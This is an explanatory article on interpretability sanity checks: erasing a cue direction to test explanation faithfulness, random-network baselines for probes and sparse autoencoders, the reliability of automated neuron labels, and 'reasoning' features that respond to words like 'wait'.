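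To test whether the explanation depends on this information, Eftekharizadeh erased it. If h is the activations and v is the direction, scaled to length 1, then:

h(edited) = h − (h · v) v

The clearest effect came from Llama-3.2-3B, where R² was 0.95. Erasing the direction had a tiny but nonzero effect on the explanation's first word, changing it by 0.0028 on the same scale (confidence interval 0.0022 to 0.0035).

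One control was a random direction drawn to match the overall spread of the activations. The other came from the same fitting procedure, with the option labels scrambled separately for each question. The table gives results for three random draws of each.

| Direction erased | Effect on the first word |
|---|---|
| Fitted to the expert's real choices | 0.0028 |
| Fitted to scrambled labels | 0.0018, 0.0022, 0.0017 |
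| Random | −0.0010, −0.0003, −0.0007 |

The scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, and this did not meet the rules fixed in advance, which required a share reliably below 50%. The result would have looked convincing if the random direction had been the only control.

The random direction did not reveal the problem because it reflects every way activations vary, including variation between questions that is unrelated to the expert. The fitting procedure uses only the differences between runs with different cues, so any direction it produces will point toward the part of the activations that changes with the cue, even if the labels are meaningless. Most of the effect may therefore come from disturbing that part, regardless of which option the expert named.

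For the same reason, the scrambled control is probably too strict. Its direction is a weighted sum of the same differences, and the real option effects account for about 95% of the variation in those differences. The scrambled direction must therefore be mostly a mixture of real option directions, so erasing it could remove some real information about the cue. Eftekharizadeh gives a different reason for calling the control a stress test: scrambling also changes which pairs of options the fit compares.

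### One partial pass

Llama-3.2-1B met the standard on one of two tests. That test replaced the activations along the direction, rather than erasing them, with the values they have when the expert names the other option. The effect was 0.0005 and exceeded both controls in all three draws.

However, the edits differed in size. Scaling every direction to length 1 does not make the edits equal. If the activations measure 3 along one direction and 1 along another, erasing the first removes three times as much. In the replacement test, the edit to the cue direction was about three times as large as the edit to the scrambled direction and twelve times as large as the edit to the random one. If effects grow in proportion to edit size, equal edits would raise the scrambled direction's share from about 20% to around half, which is roughly the limit.

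This imbalance is built into the test. The cue direction was fitted to the difference between runs with different cues, so it captures more of that difference than a control does. Even a model that used the cue would have had trouble passing cleanly. Eftekharizadeh reports the result as a pass because the rules were fixed in advance, but does not treat it as proof that the model uses the cue.

Results from the same model also show why the final test needed fresh questions. On an earlier set, erasing the cue direction had an effect of 0.0018, and the confidence interval excluded zero. On the final set, the effect was −0.0006, and the interval included zero.

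### Why failure means "not established"

These results do not rule out that the models use the cue when they write their explanations. Each erasure or replacement changed one direction, at one position, in one early layer. The sentence about the expert was still in the prompt, so the model could read it again while writing the explanation, much as the complaint filter can still detect "refund" after someone deletes "broken". The cue might also be stored in a form that no single direction captures. Eftekharizadeh therefore concludes only that these tests have not established that the explanation uses the cue.

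Some evidence suggests that the explanation responds to the option the expert names. Changing that option slightly changes the probabilities of the explanation's first word, although the answer being explained stays the same. But the change also makes the expert disagree with that answer instead of agreeing with it, and the model may be reacting only to the disagreement.

### Untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis involved so many statistical tests that some came out positive by chance.

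*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem. In its opening example, a probe on the language model BERT distinguishes positive from negative film reviews better than chance, even though BERT's weights are random and it has learned nothing. This can happen by chance, but it can also happen because a random network still converts a given word into numbers in a consistent way, so a probe can learn which numbers go with "terrific". The surrogate explanation credits the network with working out sentiment that was already present in the words.

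The paper proposes extending to internal features the kind of check that others had applied to heatmaps. Researchers run the same analysis on B copies of the network with random weights and calculate:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the real one) / (B + 1)

If 4 out of 100 random networks match the real one, p is 5/101, or about 0.05. Twenty random networks are enough to get p below 0.05 if none of them matches the real one.

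The researchers tried this on three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each. For film-review sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing, but none was significantly better than the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better than the random networks. The third task was to predict the coordinates of places from their names, using a small model, Pythia-160M. The random networks for this task kept the trained word embeddings, the numbers that represent each word before processing. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and passing them through random layers lowered it to 0.38. The last trained layers did clearly better than the random ones, so training had added some geographical information beyond what the embeddings contained.

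A test with a 5% threshold will still pass up to one in twenty networks that have nothing to find, so the paper's claim that no dead salmons (false positives) can remain if all the weights are randomized is too strong. A pass shows only that training made the information easier to read, and the model may never use it. A failure doesn't mean that the information is missing, as the paper points out for parts of speech.

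Random networks don't help with overdetermination, as in the complaint filter that needs only one of two words. If either of two internal units can produce the output alone, an explanation that names only the first passes the usual test as easily as one that names only the second. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which edits would distinguish the two explanations.

### Labels for neurons

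A large model has too many internal features for people to describe, so researchers have other language models write the labels. In 2023, Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. To score each label, they had GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's responses, then compared the predictions with the real responses.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked 300 neuron labels from the best-scoring 0.6%. Only 64% of the phrases that fitted a label activated its neuron, and 50% of the phrases that activated the neuron fitted the label. One neuron labeled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not to "Thursday" in another.

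A wrong label can easily get a high score, because the scoring used ten excerpts for each neuron, five that activated it strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake shows up only if one of the random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, the chance of catching the mistake is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by writing sentences for every part of the label.

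They also used patching to test whether the labeled neurons affected the output. For example, GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is". If certain neurons represent the year, then copying in their values from a prompt about 2000 should make the model answer 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 labels did no better than random ones. Neurons chosen because their activity tracked the concept did much better, so the poor result wasn't due to the patching. But no single neuron was enough to change the output, which suggests the concepts are spread over many neurons.

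### Autoencoders trained on random networks

Sparse autoencoders are meant to solve this problem. They approximate the activations x as a sum of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, each multiplied by a number z that is usually zero:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each direction is a feature. Training rewards a close approximation and limits how many features are active at once. One language model then labels a feature from the texts that activate it most, and another uses the label to predict which new texts will activate it.

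Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In many settings, the labels for the autoencoders' features scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models. In another control, each occurrence of a word received new random numbers, and the scores fell almost to chance. The random copies evidently scored well because they still represented each word consistently.

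The features did differ in a way that the scores did not reflect. In the random networks, a feature tended to respond to one or a few specific words. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as expected if they represented more abstract ideas. A label that names a single word can be perfectly accurate for a random network, so its high score is not evidence that the network has learned a concept. The paper's title is somewhat stronger than its results, since scores for random copies of the smaller models were relatively low.

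In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized the autoencoder instead of the language model. They compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values. The first score in the table is the share of variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces. The second measures how well its features can be used to edit facts, for instance to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. The two scores come from different autoencoder designs.

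| Version | Variation reproduced | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | Up to 0.78 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.58 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Activation patterns fixed at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The labels scored 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the version kept near its random start. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current scores are not enough to show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. However, they rely mainly on the version kept near its random start (the table's second row). Its directions could turn up to 37 degrees from where they started, which leaves plenty of room for learning in 2,304 dimensions, so they were not really random. The versions with fixed parts did noticeably worse on both measures in the table, and when the activation patterns were fixed, only about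 30% of the labels scored above 0.7.

Their more damaging test used artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs reproduced about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth recovered 43%.

Researchers still rely on label scores. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses them to show that neurons are easy to interpret in a new kind of language model where only some neurons can be active at once. The sparse model's neurons scored 0.866, compared with 0.667 for an ordinary network of the same width and 0.5 for random guessing. The ordinary network controls for width, but random networks can also get high label scores, so an untrained copy of the sparse model would be needed to show how much of the 0.866 comes from training.

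### "Reasoning" features that respond to "wait"

To find the features involved in reasoning, researchers often look for ones that are more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. But reasoning text also contains many words such as "wait" and "but", which could activate these features on their own. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* by taking a few of the words that most activated each candidate feature and inserting them into text that contained no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated 45% to 90% of the candidates.

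Ma and colleagues also explain why autoencoders might favor such words. Suppose the activations during reasoning have one component of size 3 for the word "wait" and another of size 3 for the reasoning itself. Because the reasoning takes a different form each time, its component is spread over 100 directions at about 0.3 each. A common training penalty reduces every value by a fixed amount, say 0.5, and sets anything smaller to zero. The value for "wait" falls to 2.5, while all 100 values for the reasoning become zero. They offer this simplified model as motivation, not as a description of how real autoencoders train.

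For the features that didn't respond to inserted words, a language model looked for counterexamples by writing non-reasoning text that activated the feature and paraphrasing reasoning so that it no longer did. No feature passed every test. This standard is strict, because a determined search will find exceptions to almost any label. Ma and colleagues also classified each feature by its strongest response to several ways of inserting words, which makes a positive result more likely. Even so, a feature that activates when someone adds "wait" to ordinary text needs a label other than "reasoning".
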